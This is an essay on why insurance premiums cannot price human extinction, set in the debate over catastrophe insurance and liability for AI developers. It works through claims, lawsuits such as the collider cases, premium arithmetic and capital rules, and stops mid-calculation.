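# Why insurance cannot price human extinction or the total collapse of civilization

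## What a premium measures, and what the argument about extinction claims

Insurers promise to pay money after a loss, but after human extinction nobody would be left to claim the money or pay it. Several writers on AI and the law have concluded that no insurer can cover extinction, so any premium a company charged for it would not be a price for that risk. This matters because lawyers and economists now propose that companies building advanced AI systems carry insurance against catastrophes, and some of the experts they cite count extinction among the possible catastrophes. Interpreting a figure quoted in that debate requires knowing what a premium ordinarily measures.

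### How an insurer arrives at a premium

An insurance policy is a contract in which the buyer, or policyholder, pays a sum in advance, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay if a stated loss occurs during the term, usually a year. After a loss, the policyholder makes a claim, a request for payment with evidence attached, and the insurer checks whether the policy covers the loss and how much it comes to. Most policies have a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. Most also have exclusions, kinds of loss the insurer won't pay for.

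Take fire. The yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh. Suppose, with invented dollar amounts, that every fire does $60,000 of damage and that the insurer covers all of it. Then:

Fair premium = probability of the loss × payment if it occurs = 1/300 × $60,000 = $200 a year

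The fair premium is what the insurer expects to pay out on the policy, before costs and profit. For each kind of loss covered, the insurer multiplies the probability of the loss by the payment, then adds the results. The payment need not match the owner's loss. If a house has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down, lowering the policy's limit to $40,000 would reduce the fair premium to about $133, although the fire would be just as likely and the owner would lose just as much.

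An insurer could not stay in business on the fair premium alone, because it must pay staff and brokers, hold capital and make a profit for its owners. The amount it adds to cover these is called the loading. With a loading of $100, the owner in the example pays $300, a third of which reflects the business of selling insurance rather than the risk of fire.

The calculation works because the insurer sells many policies. With 30,000 such houses, it expects 100 fires a year and $6 million in payments, against $9 million in premiums. If fires strike independently of one another, 120 fires would be an unusually bad year, and payments would still be only $7.2 million. The insurer sets aside reserves for the claims it expects and holds further capital for worse years. Regulators usually want enough capital to absorb a loss that should occur only once in 200 years. A sound insurer can therefore pay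 in nearly every year, but nobody requires it to be able to pay in all of them.

Liability insurance covers money that the policyholder is legally required to pay to other people. If a blasting company's dynamite throws rubble onto a passer-by, the passer-by can sue, a court or a settlement fixes the amount, and the company's insurer pays it up to the policy's limit. Most of the proposals about AI are for liability insurance, since the victims of an AI disaster would mostly be strangers to the company that built the system.

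For fire and for rubble alike, a payment needs four things:

- a provable loss, so that somebody can show what happened and what it cost;
- a claimant, somebody entitled to the money who is there to ask for it;
- a court, or some other authority that can force the insurer to pay if it refuses;
- a solvent payer whose money still has value.

People rarely notice these conditions because an ordinary disaster leaves them intact. For example, a fire that destroys a house does not destroy the owner's bank or the county court.

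These four conditions differ from the features that insurers look for when deciding whether a risk is insurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, lists the usual features: many independent and similar policyholders, accidental losses, losses with a definite time, place, cause and amount, a calculable chance of loss, and premiums that buyers can afford. An insurer that ignores these features will probably lose money, whereas if one of the four conditions fails, there is no payment.

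### Extinction, total collapse and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human being, which Leigh's lecture describes as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." Total collapse is a catastrophe that some people survive, but that leaves no state, court or currency anywhere able to enforce or settle a contract. In disempowerment, people survive but humanity has lost control of its institutions and its future, perhaps for good. What is true of extinction does not automatically apply to the other two cases, because total collapse leaves possible claimants but no courts, and disempowerment might leave both, with somebody or something else in charge of them.

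Published probabilities often combine these outcomes. The Australian Treasury lecture first presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over the coming century as the odds of extinction, and later as the odds of an "existential catastrophe", which for Ord also includes a collapse without recovery. It also reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answers to questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Neither the estimate nor the survey gives a probability of extinction alone. Trout and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which could lead to any of the three outcomes or to none of them.

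### The argument and the people who have made it

In its short form the argument has four steps.

1. A premium is a price for a risk only so far as it covers what the insurer expects to pay if that risk comes about.
2. The insurer can pay only where there is a provable loss, a claimant, a court and a solvent payer.
3. Extinction removes them. The absence of any one would be enough.
4. So the insurer expects to pay nothing for extinction, however likely extinction is, and no part of any premium is a price for it.

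The argument often comes up in conversation as an objection to making AI companies buy "apocalypse insurance". People point out that an insurer would gladly sell such a policy for next to nothing because it would never have to pay. Defenders reply that AI companies would have to pay the people at risk in advance, which would make the arrangement something other than insurance.

In print, the argument comes mostly from work on liability. "There is no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction," the law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adding that nobody could sue either if a catastrophe had stopped the legal system from working. In his interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls such harms "practically non-compensable", meaning that no lawsuit could make up for them. He puts most of the expected harm from AI in scenarios where compensation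 would not be feasible, according to the abstract of his law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risks they create by adding damages for the unrealised risk to lawsuits over smaller accidents.

Cristian Trout, the lead author of the 2026 report, reached the same conclusion through the economics of insurance. Economists call a person or firm judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court would award, and so has little reason to fear being sued. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) described existential risk as an extreme case of this, in which few if any parties could be held responsible for the harm afterwards, and proposed a government fee on AI developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) wrote that literally existential risks are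 "obviously (commercially) uninsurable". The word "commercially" leaves open the possibility that a state could insure what companies cannot. By July 2026, Trout and colleagues had dropped this qualification, writing that "no institution can insure extinction risks", though they think that covering other risks correlated with extinction may help to control extinction risk.

The published record is thinner than it looks. Trout is the corresponding author of the 2026 report and Weil is one of its contributors, so the statements come largely from two people and their collaborators. The report's front matter also warns that its contributors do not all endorse every claim. The statements assert the point more than they argue it, with the words "obviously" and "of course". This is understandable, since each writer wanted to get on to a remedy, but it leaves others to check the steps. The concession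 in the 2026 report carries some extra weight because it comes from a firm with a commercial interest in widening the market for AI insurance, writing with people from the insurers Generali and QBE and the broker Aon.

The conclusion also does not imply that avoiding extinction is worth little. Leigh's lecture cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which people who care nothing for future generations should still spend more than 8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI. Jones estimates what safety is worth to the people who would otherwise die. A fair premium is an estimate of what an insurer will pay out, so it can be zero even when reducing the risk is worth more than 8 per cent of GDP a year.

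### Uncertainty, size and correlation

People often mistake the argument for one of three more familiar complaints about catastrophic risk, because all three also apply to extinction. But those complaints concern obstacles that insurers have at least partly overcome for other risks.

Knowing the exact probability of extinction would not let insurers price it, because the payment would be zero. If every insurer knew the chance of extinction next year to be exactly 1 in 1,000, each would multiply 1/1,000 by zero and get zero. A separate difficulty is that nobody knows the probability. Fire insurers have long runs of data, whereas estimates of species-ending risks rest, as the Australian Treasury lecture says, on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when nobody can state the probabilities in the way an actuary would. AI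 risks are even harder to estimate because the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues expect models built on past claims to lag behind AI systems, because the length of the tasks these systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. They want underwriters to rely more on direct tests of how the systems perform. Such tests might well make ordinary AI accidents insurable.

Another complaint is that the loss is too big. Trout's 2025 article estimates that any one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage, and that the surplus available to all property and casualty insurers in the United States is about $1.1 trillion. Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that would cover 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Weil groups a disaster of that size with extinction and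 the breakdown of the courts as practically non-compensable. The grouping makes sense for his purposes, since in all three cases the developer escapes paying in full, but it hides a difference in what a premium measures. A disaster that kills a million people still leaves heirs, courts and an insurer that pays up to its limit, and the premium reflects the part it pays.

More capital can also make larger losses insurable. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government stands behind that. Such layering doesn't help with extinction, however small the policy. Any insurer could afford a one-dollar extinction policy, but none could ever pay the claim because no one would be left.

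The remaining complaint is about correlation. The fire insurer above relied on houses burning independently of one another. A wildfire that burned all 30,000 would cost it $1.8 billion, two hundred times its yearly premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues worry about it for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers deal with accumulation by buying insurance of their own, by spreading their business across places and trades, and, when that fails, by turning to the state. They stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and resumed because the federal government provided a guarantee.

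Extinction would hit every policyholder at once, but an insurer that had sold only one policy would be just as unable to pay, because it would not survive either. The state's guarantee fails for the same reason. It works for terrorism because the government and its taxpayers outlast the attack, and Trout notes in the 2024 paper that governments are also judgment-proof when it comes to existential risks.

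These arguments lead to different expectations. A reader who thinks of extinction as a very large, very uncertain or very correlated loss will expect a price to appear once there is enough data, enough capital or a treasury willing to cover the loss. If a company then announced a figure, that reader might take it for the price.

One way to check whether a premium, bet, bond yield or fee measures the probability of extinction is to ask whether it would change if that probability changed and nothing else did. If the chance of a house fire doubled from 1 in 300 to 1 in 150, the fair premium in the example would double from $200 to $400, and a competent insurer would raise its quote. The same test for extinction supposes that its chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 while the chance of every loss that people would survive stays the same. Those other chances must be held fixed because dangerous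 technology may make survivable disasters and extinction more likely together, and a premium that rises with the survivable disasters can seem to track extinction when it does not.

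## Following a claim for extinction from loss to payment

Whether a premium would respond to a higher chance of extinction depends on whether the insurer could ever pay for extinction. Under a hypothetical policy, an insurer promises an AI developer $1 billion if every human dies during the policy year. The policy has no exclusions, its wording plainly covers extinction, and a large insurer could afford the sum. In June, every human dies.

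### From the loss to the payment

A claim begins when the policyholder notifies the insurer of a loss. The policyholder then sends a proof of loss, a signed statement of what happened and what it cost, and the insurer has an adjuster check it. Extinction would leave plenty of physical evidence, such as dark cities and unharvested fields, but nobody could sign the statement or check it, so the claim would fail the condition that a loss be provable.

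Even if someone were there to prove the event, the amount would be hard to settle. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article by the law professor Eric Johnson on lawsuits to stop a particle collider, compares several valuations. Judge Richard Posner had put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion by valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future people. Johnson valued each life at $5 million, a figure economists infer from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and got $30 quadrillion. When he counted every year of human life until the Sun overheats the Earth, he got $3.87 septillion. He concluded that such sums are of little use to a court. The imaginary policy avoids this problem by naming a fixed sum, as life policies do.

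Someone must then make the claim. The developer is a company, which does not legally die with its staff, so on paper it would still own the claim. But a company can act only through people. An individual's claim would pass to an estate, then to heirs, and in most legal systems to the state if there were no heirs. Lawmakers designed these rules so that there would always be someone to inherit, but extinction would leave no heirs and no officials to act for the state. Nobody could claim early either, because the insured event has not happened while the last person is alive.

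If an insurer refuses to pay, the policyholder needs a court to give judgment and then officers or banks to carry it out. Johnson writes that if a collider destroyed the planet, there would be no legal problem with suing the laboratory for damages, "though the practical problem is plain." No judge would be left to hear the case, and no bailiff to enforce the judgment.

The last step is the transfer of money. An insurer keeps most of its reserves in bonds and similar assets, which are promises by governments and companies to pay later. Those promises have value because people will go on working, paying taxes and buying things. After extinction they would be worthless, and the insurer would have no staff to send the payment. Even if a computer moved $1 billion into the developer's account, nobody would be selling anything.

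Extinction removes all four conditions, but ordinary insurance can fail when only one is missing. After the Second World War, some European insurers refused to pay the heirs of people murdered in the camps because the heirs had no death certificates. Insurers today hold life insurance money that nobody has claimed because the relatives never knew about the policy. Some insurers go bankrupt. In 1923, German insurers could pay their life policies in full with marks that had lost nearly all their value. In each case only one condition failed, and courts, banks and most of the people concerned still existed.

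### Life insurance

Insurers sell policies on death every day, so death itself can't be what makes extinction uninsurable. A life policy pays a beneficiary when the insured person dies. Suppose a woman has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year and her policy would pay her husband $500,000. The fair premium is $500. If she dies, a doctor or registrar certifies the death, her husband sends in the certificate, and the insurer pays him. The claim can be paid without her because her husband and the insurer outlive her.

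The arrangement still works when more people die. If her husband dies in the same car crash, the money goes to a second beneficiary or to her estate. If a flood kills their whole town, relatives elsewhere can claim. A pandemic that killed millions might bankrupt some life insurers, but other insurers, heirs and courts would remain. Payment becomes less certain as the death toll rises, but it becomes impossible only when nobody is left to receive it.

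Unless her policy excludes extinction, it nominally covers it, because the death of everyone includes her own. But her husband and everyone at the insurer would also be dead. Her $500 is the price of insuring against the ways she might die while other people live.

### Why liability insurance fails a step earlier

Under the imaginary policy, the insurer owes the $1 billion, although nobody can collect it. A liability insurer would owe nothing, because it reimburses only what the policyholder must legally pay to other people. Many liability insurers also pay for the policyholder's defence, but only if someone sues.

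After extinction, no plaintiff remains to win a judgment or reach a settlement, so the policyholder never becomes legally obliged to pay. If a machine carried out every insurance contract exactly as written after the last death, it would send the developer $1 billion under the imaginary policy but nothing under a liability policy, because the liability insurer would owe nothing.

American law reduces the liability further. Johnson explains that surviving relatives can recover damages under wrongful-death statutes, and the dead person's estate can recover for pain suffered before death, but generally nobody recovers for the death itself. Someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will usually owe nothing. In a quick extinction, every victim would die instantly and leave no surviving family or loved ones, so Johnson remarks, with some irony, that the legal loss from an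 accident that destroyed the planet might be nothing.

Weil has proposed changing this rule to widen the damages available when people die. That would raise awards after accidents that leave survivors, and so raise the premiums for insuring against those accidents. It would not create a liability for extinction, because an estate needs a living person to act for it.

### Weil's three kinds of non-compensable harm

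Weil told Filan that practically non-compensable harm comes in three kinds. They differ in what survives.

| Kind of harm | Claimant | Court | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | None | None |
| Harm that stops the legal system from working | Survivors | None able to enforce a judgment | Perhaps, but nobody can compel payment |
| Harm too large to insure | Victims and heirs | Working | Pays up to its insurance and assets, then goes bankrupt |

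The size at which a harm becomes uninsurable depends on the insurance market. In his law review article, Weil assumed a threshold of $1 trillion, far more coverage than he believes insurers now sell. He suggested to Filan that courts should start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proves it can buy more coverage. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would apply to harms up to that amount. Extinction would remain non-compensable however much coverage a developer could buy.

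Adding more defendants doesn't help either. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's online summary of his article, a reader suggested sharing liability among the company, its programmers and the operator. Weil replied that this does little good when "no one is alive to sue or be sued". Even for harms short of extinction that are too large to insure, he thought sharing liability would raise the maximum victims could recover by less than a factor of ten.

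Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, separates all three kinds from "legally noncompensable" harms, for which the law offers no claim. Election interference is one example. In another, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system too soon and it hurts somebody. Weil thinks a court could not plausibly hold Meta liable. A legislature could still create a claim, because the victims, the courts and Meta's money all remain, but no change in the law would produce a claimant after extinction.

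### Attempts to repair the claim

One proposal is a state guarantee, which helps when a loss is too big for private insurers. Trout explains that governments offer such guarantees because they cannot credibly threaten to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry fail. Since they will probably end up paying anyway, they can reduce their own exposure by making companies contribute beforehand. He adds that this reasoning does not apply to existential risks, for which governments are also judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe). Even with a guarantee, extinction would leave no claimant or court.

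Holding the payout in a trust protects against the chance that the payer is bankrupt or unwilling when the claim arrives. Investors in catastrophe bonds already put the full payment into a trust account, and the trustee releases it to an insurer if, for example, a hurricane of a stated strength makes landfall. A trust for extinction could likewise hold the whole $1 billion from the first day. But after extinction there would be no trustee to release the money, no court to enforce the terms, and no beneficiary to receive it. Holding gold instead of dollars would protect the trust against inflation, but gold would also be worthless with nobody left to use it.

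Automatic payment by software could get further than an ordinary claim. Some insurers already sell parametric policies, which pay a fixed sum when an instrument records, say, an earthquake above a certain magnitude, without any inspection of the damage. Programmers can write similar terms into a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, with the money deposited in advance. Sensors might then supply the proof of loss, the program might enforce payment in place of a court, and the deposit might supply the money in place of a solvent insurer. The whole system would have to keep working without power station crews, though perhaps only for a few hours. Even if it did, the program would credit a dead person's account in a currency that nobody would accept.

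If AI systems outlived humanity and went on trading with one another, one of them might own an account and find the payment useful. But the payment would compensate no human being, so a buyer who cared about people would have no reason to pay for the policy. The machines would also have to run any legal system that let one of them claim.

The most thorough solution is to put the insurer somewhere other than Earth. An insurer on Mars with its own reserves might survive the death of everyone on Earth, but it would have nobody to pay unless beneficiaries lived there too. If only the beneficiaries were on Mars, their claim would be against a company that no longer existed. If both were on Mars, with a court and a currency that did not depend on Earth, all four conditions would hold. The insurer could then price the loss of Earth's population as it prices other deaths, however large the sum. But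 people would have survived, so the insured event would no longer be extinction. It would not be extinction if people survived in a refuge under a mountain either, but they would probably have no court, which would make the event a total collapse. At present the only people off the planet are a few astronauts who depend on supplies from Earth.

An insurer could also promise to pay before anybody has died. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will certainly kill everyone in six months, and a policy pays on their announcement. The claimant, the court and the insurer would all still exist, but the money's value would depend on what people were still willing to sell. Early payment makes more sense for a slow extinction. If everyone became infertile, the last generation might live for decades with working banks and courts, and money could buy care in old age. Insurers could in principle price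 an infertility policy, but it would cover infertility among living people, and the price would have to leave out any extinction that gave no warning. Early payment works better than the other repairs because it does not try to insure the final death.

Software or a deposit could conceivably replace the judge, the adjuster and the insurer, but nothing can replace the claimant, because if anyone were alive to be paid, extinction would not have happened.

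### Suing before the event

Nobody can sue after extinction, so people who fear it have to sue beforehand. Several did so in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. They feared that its collisions might produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the machine, since money would be useless to them after extinction.

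In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, acting without lawyers, sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii described three disasters that the plaintiffs thought possible: a black hole, a reaction that would turn the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, and a runaway reaction started by a particle called a magnetic monopole. The plaintiffs' legal argument was much narrower. They said the agencies had not properly studied the collider's environmental effects, which American law requires for any "major Federal action".

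Gillmor found that the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and had a seat without a vote on CERN's council. She therefore had no jurisdiction and dismissed the case in September 2008 without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process.

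Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal for a different reason, in a ruling that does not count as precedent. They held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff needs a credible threat of injury, caused by the defendant, that a ruling could remedy. The judges called his fear speculative and said that the United States did not control the collider and that an order against American agencies would not stop CERN. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists including two Nobel laureates, had also argued that the claim contained no "particularized" injury, meaning a harm to the plaintiff personally. That requirement is hard to meet when the danger is to everybody on Earth.

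European plaintiffs did no better, according to Johnson. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. German courts refused to order the government to use its CERN membership to block full-power operation, and the plaintiff had appealed to the constitutional court by early 2009. The European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

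For extinction, the four conditions never hold at the same time. In 2008 there were plaintiffs, courts and a well-funded defendant, but no loss to prove. After an extinction the loss would be real, but there would be no plaintiffs, courts or defendant left.

Johnson thought a suit for an injunction could succeed because, unlike damages, an injunction does not depend on a past loss. American judges grant injunctions where money paid afterwards would not be an adequate remedy, and extinction is the clearest such case. His main precedent is a 1946 decision in which a railway company sought to stop a Kentucky coal mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, partly because money could pay for damage to the track and partly because a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeal court reversed him, writing that "a court of equity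 will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Most courts have been less willing to act on a danger that may never materialise, and Johnson admits that injunctions against mere risk are rare.

Johnson also saw that a court would struggle to assess the risk, because judges could not check the physics and almost every expert had a career or a life at stake. He wanted judges to examine the scientists' record and incentives instead of the physics. By his account, CERN and its defenders had offered three successive arguments for why black holes would be harmless or impossible, and had dropped the first two as theory changed. Only people with ties to CERN had written the major papers on the safety of the proton collisions. He thought the odds of disaster were very slim, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. He warned that if judges blocked whatever they could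 not understand, frivolous objectors could halt any sufficiently complicated research.

None of the courts in 2008 got far enough to try Johnson's method. A court order binds only parties within the court's jurisdiction, and CERN had immunity in both countries its tunnel crosses. Johnson believed that a court in Illinois could have heard a case, because CERN relied on computing at a laboratory near Chicago. The Hawaii plaintiffs never properly served CERN, so a ruling in their favour would not have stopped the collider.

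## Calculating the premium, for the seller and for the buyer

No insurer could ever pay a claim for extinction, so the payment that belongs in its premium calculation is zero, whatever sum the policy names. An underwriter can see the effect by writing out the fair premium one outcome at a time:

Fair premium = (probability of outcome 1 × payment in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × payment in outcome 2) + …

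Each payment is the sum the insurer would actually pay, which can be less than it promised. *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987) examines policies that sometimes don't pay, for instance because the insurer has gone bankrupt or the loss fell within a waiting period. In the paper, the premium counts only the losses that the insurer pays. In one example, the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of a loss and the insurer leaves one loss in ten unpaid, so it prices the policy on an 18 per cent chance. If it paid no losses, it would price the policy on a chance of zero.

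### A $1 trillion policy on extinction

Suppose a policy promises $1 trillion if every human dies during the year, and everyone agrees that the chance is 1 per cent. Underwriters have a quick way to price a rare event. As Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *What is a 1-in-200?*, a paper by a group of British actuaries, describe it, an underwriter who expects an event once in ten years charges at least 10 per cent of the limit each year. For an event expected once in 100 years, the same method gives 1 per cent of the limit:

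Naive premium = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The method assumes that the insurer pays the full limit when the event happens. With the payments that the insurer would actually make, the sum is:

Fair premium = (1% × $0) + (99% × $0) = $0

If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, then in 99 cases out of 100 people survive and the insurer owes nothing. In the remaining case it owes $1 trillion and cannot pay. The insurer never pays a claim, so the fair premium is zero. At a 50 per cent chance of extinction, the naive premium, which is the probability times the payout, would be $500 billion, and the fair premium would still be zero.

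An insurer that nevertheless quoted $10 billion would expect to keep all of it, less its costs. A rival could profitably offer the same policy for $9 billion, and another could offer it for $1 billion. Insurers would keep undercutting one another until the price only just covered the cost of drafting and selling the policy and keeping records, say $50,000. Trout notes that critics of insurance as a way of regulating companies have found insurers "underpricing risk in order to capture more market share" even where they do have to pay claims. Those insurers eventually lose money on the claims, but an insurer that sold extinction cover too cheaply could lose no more than its administrative costs.

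Under competition, the premium would also not reflect how likely insurers thought extinction was. An insurer certain that humanity would die out within the year and one that thought the idea absurd would both receive the premium today, spend $50,000 on paperwork and pay no claims. Both would therefore sell at any price above $50,000, and the first would have no reason to ask for more. In fire insurance, an insurer that expected more fires would charge more.

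A real quote might still be well above the cost of paperwork, most likely because of loose wording. If the policy paid out for "extinction or a comparable catastrophe", survivors of a very bad pandemic could argue that they were owed the money, and a court might agree. A careful insurer would charge for that possibility, but the charge would be the price of covering a disaster that people survive, even if the policy had "extinction" in its title.

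The insurer might also have no competitors. Trout wants lawmakers to require the leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover and to encourage a single specialist insurer to provide it, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. He doesn't suggest charging for extinction, which he regards as uninsurable. If the insurer did add $10 billion to its premiums for extinction, no rival could undercut it and the developers could not refuse to buy. The charge would then depend on the mandate and on whoever set the amount. If the insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it and the unspent $10 billion, and they could take the money back through dividends or lower premiums in any year without an extinction.

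### A policy that also covers disasters people survive

The companies in the debate about AI are more likely to buy a policy against catastrophes in general. Suppose the limit is $20 billion. If humanity survives the year, there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe big enough to use up the whole limit. Call the chance of extinction q. The year can then end in one of three ways:

- everyone dies, with probability q, and the insurer pays nothing;
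- people survive a catastrophe, with probability (1 − q) × 0.5%, and the insurer pays $20 billion;
- neither happens, and the insurer pays nothing.

Only the survivable catastrophe contributes to the premium:

Fair premium = (1 − q) × 0.5% × $20 billion

The table compares this with the figure an underwriter would get by treating extinction as one more event that triggers a $20 billion payment.

| Chance of extinction (q) | Chance that the insurer pays | Fair premium | Premium if extinction counted as a payment |
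|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1% | 0.495% | $99 million | $299 million |
| 10% | 0.45% | $90 million | $2,090 million |

The fair premium falls as extinction becomes more likely, because the insurer pays only in years that people survive, and a higher q means fewer such years. At q = 100 per cent, the fair premium for insuring the developer against every lesser disaster would be zero.

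How much the premium falls depends on what else stays the same. The table keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent among the years that people survive. When the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, as in the test proposed for any quoted figure, the premium drops from $99.9 million to $90 million. If the overall chance of a survivable catastrophe stays at 0.5 per cent instead, so that extinction replaces only uneventful years, the premium remains $100 million.

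In practice, no underwriter would notice a change of this size, because nobody knows the chance of a survivable AI catastrophe to within a factor of two, let alone to within 1 per cent of its value. If one underwriter put it at 0.25 per cent and another at 1 per cent, their fair premiums would be about $50 million and $200 million. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would lower those premiums by only $0.5 million and $2 million, far less than the difference between them. Ignoring extinction would therefore add almost no error to the premium.

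Dividing a fair premium of $99 million by the $20 billion of cover gives 0.495 per cent, which is the chance of a loss that the insurer would pay. The risk of extinction lowers that figure only slightly.

The example treats the two risks as separate, but they may well rise together, because a more capable AI system might be better able to cause both. Suppose a new model raises the chance of extinction from 1 to 2 per cent and the chance of a survivable catastrophe from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The fair premium then rises from $99 million to $196 million. The whole increase comes from the higher chance of a survivable catastrophe, though an observer might mistake it for a charge for extinction. If the chance of extinction had stayed at 1 per cent, the premium would have risen to $198 million, so the extra chance of extinction lowered it by $2 million.

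The two risks could also move in opposite directions. A developer might fix the faults its insurer asks about, which cause small and medium accidents, while building systems that are more dangerous in the worst case. If the chance of a survivable catastrophe fell to 0.25 per cent while the chance of extinction rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the fair premium would fall from $99 million to $47.5 million. Whether the two risks would rise together is an open question that premiums cannot help to answer, because they would look the same either way.

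### Capital rules

Insurers must hold capital for bad years, and they use the loading to pay a return to the investors who supply it. Regulators might therefore seem able to make premiums reflect the risk of extinction by requiring insurers to hold capital against it.

In the European Union, the Solvency II directive sets how much capital an insurer needs. According to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, the amount must equal the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent over one year. Own funds are roughly an insurer's assets minus what it owes. The Value-at-Risk here is the loss that the insurer should exceed in only one year out of 200.

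The standard does not reflect how bad losses are beyond the 1-in-200 line. Heath and colleagues point out that two companies can have the same 1-in-200 loss but very different average losses in worse years. If everyone put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000, it would lie beyond the line, and the insurer would need no extra capital for it even if the regulator took the promise to pay at face value.

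Even if extinction were likelier than 1 in 200, and so within the range of events the rules cover, the rules would not produce a price for it. They measure losses to an insurer's own funds, and an insurer would lose none to extinction claims because it would never pay any. The calculation also assumes that the insurer will carry on as "a going concern". The drafters meant an insurer that keeps selling policies rather than one that is winding down, and they probably gave no thought to extinction. But a calculation that assumes the insurer will be in business next year cannot account for an event that ends all companies.

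A very literal regulator could insist on the capital anyway. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the 1-in-200 loss on the $1 trillion policy is the full $1 trillion, so the insurer would have to raise about as much capital as the whole American property and casualty industry has. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year for putting it at risk, the insurer would have to charge $50 billion a year. That is five times the naive premium, but it hardly reflects how likely extinction is. The charge for capital would be the same if the chance were 30 per cent and zero if it were 0.4 per cent, because it depends only on whether the chance is above 1 in 200.

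Capital charges can also mislead in a more ordinary way. An insurer that sold the $20 billion mixed policy and little else might choose to hold the full $20 billion in reserve. At the same 5 per cent, the capital loading would be $1 billion a year, about ten times the fair premium of $99 million, and the developer would pay roughly $1.1 billion. That is 5.5 per cent of the limit, which happens to be close to some published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. But most of the 5.5 per cent is what investors charge for tying up their money, and nearly all the rest reflects the chance of a catastrophe that people survive. A large insurer with many unrelated policies could hold much less capital for the same risk and charge much less.

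Critics of the 1-in-200 standard have mostly complained that nobody can estimate such rare losses. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, notes that 200 years earlier Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars and has since acquired cars, apartment blocks and new legal systems. Heath and colleagues add that in 2009 a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had at best 16 years of its own data. They also warn against defining the standard as one company in 200 failing each year, because that overlooks events that hit the whole market at once. These are good reasons to distrust capital figures for hurricanes or financial crises, but neither better data nor a standard as strict as 1 in 10,000 would raise the extinction payment above zero.

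### Why a buyer would want no cover

Even if competition lowered the price of an extinction policy to the cost of its paperwork, the buyer would be better off without it. Economists usually explain why people buy insurance by assuming that each extra dollar matters less to a person the more she already has. They express this with a utility function, which gives a number for how well off someone is with a given amount of money. In this model, a person facing a risk picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A homeowner will pay more than the fair premium for fire insurance because a dollar matters more to her after a fire, when she is poorer, than in an ordinary year.

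This assumes that a dollar is equally useful to her with or without the fire, as long as she is equally rich in both cases. Some losses change how useful money is. Someone who has lost her sight, for example, may get less from it because she can no longer enjoy some of the things she used to buy. Economists model such losses with state-dependent utility, a separate utility function for each state of the world. Extinction is an extreme case, because money then has no use at all.

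Let W be the buyer's wealth, I the amount of cover and c the price per dollar of cover, so the premium is c × I. If people survive, the buyer has W − cI. If they don't, the buyer's wealth makes no difference, so that state has a constant value D, which can be as low as one likes.

Expected utility = (1 − q) × U(W − cI) + q × D

U is the utility of money in the state where people survive. Now add one more dollar of cover. The premium rises by c, which the buyer feels only if people survive. Expected utility therefore changes by

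−(1 − q) × c × U′(W − cI)

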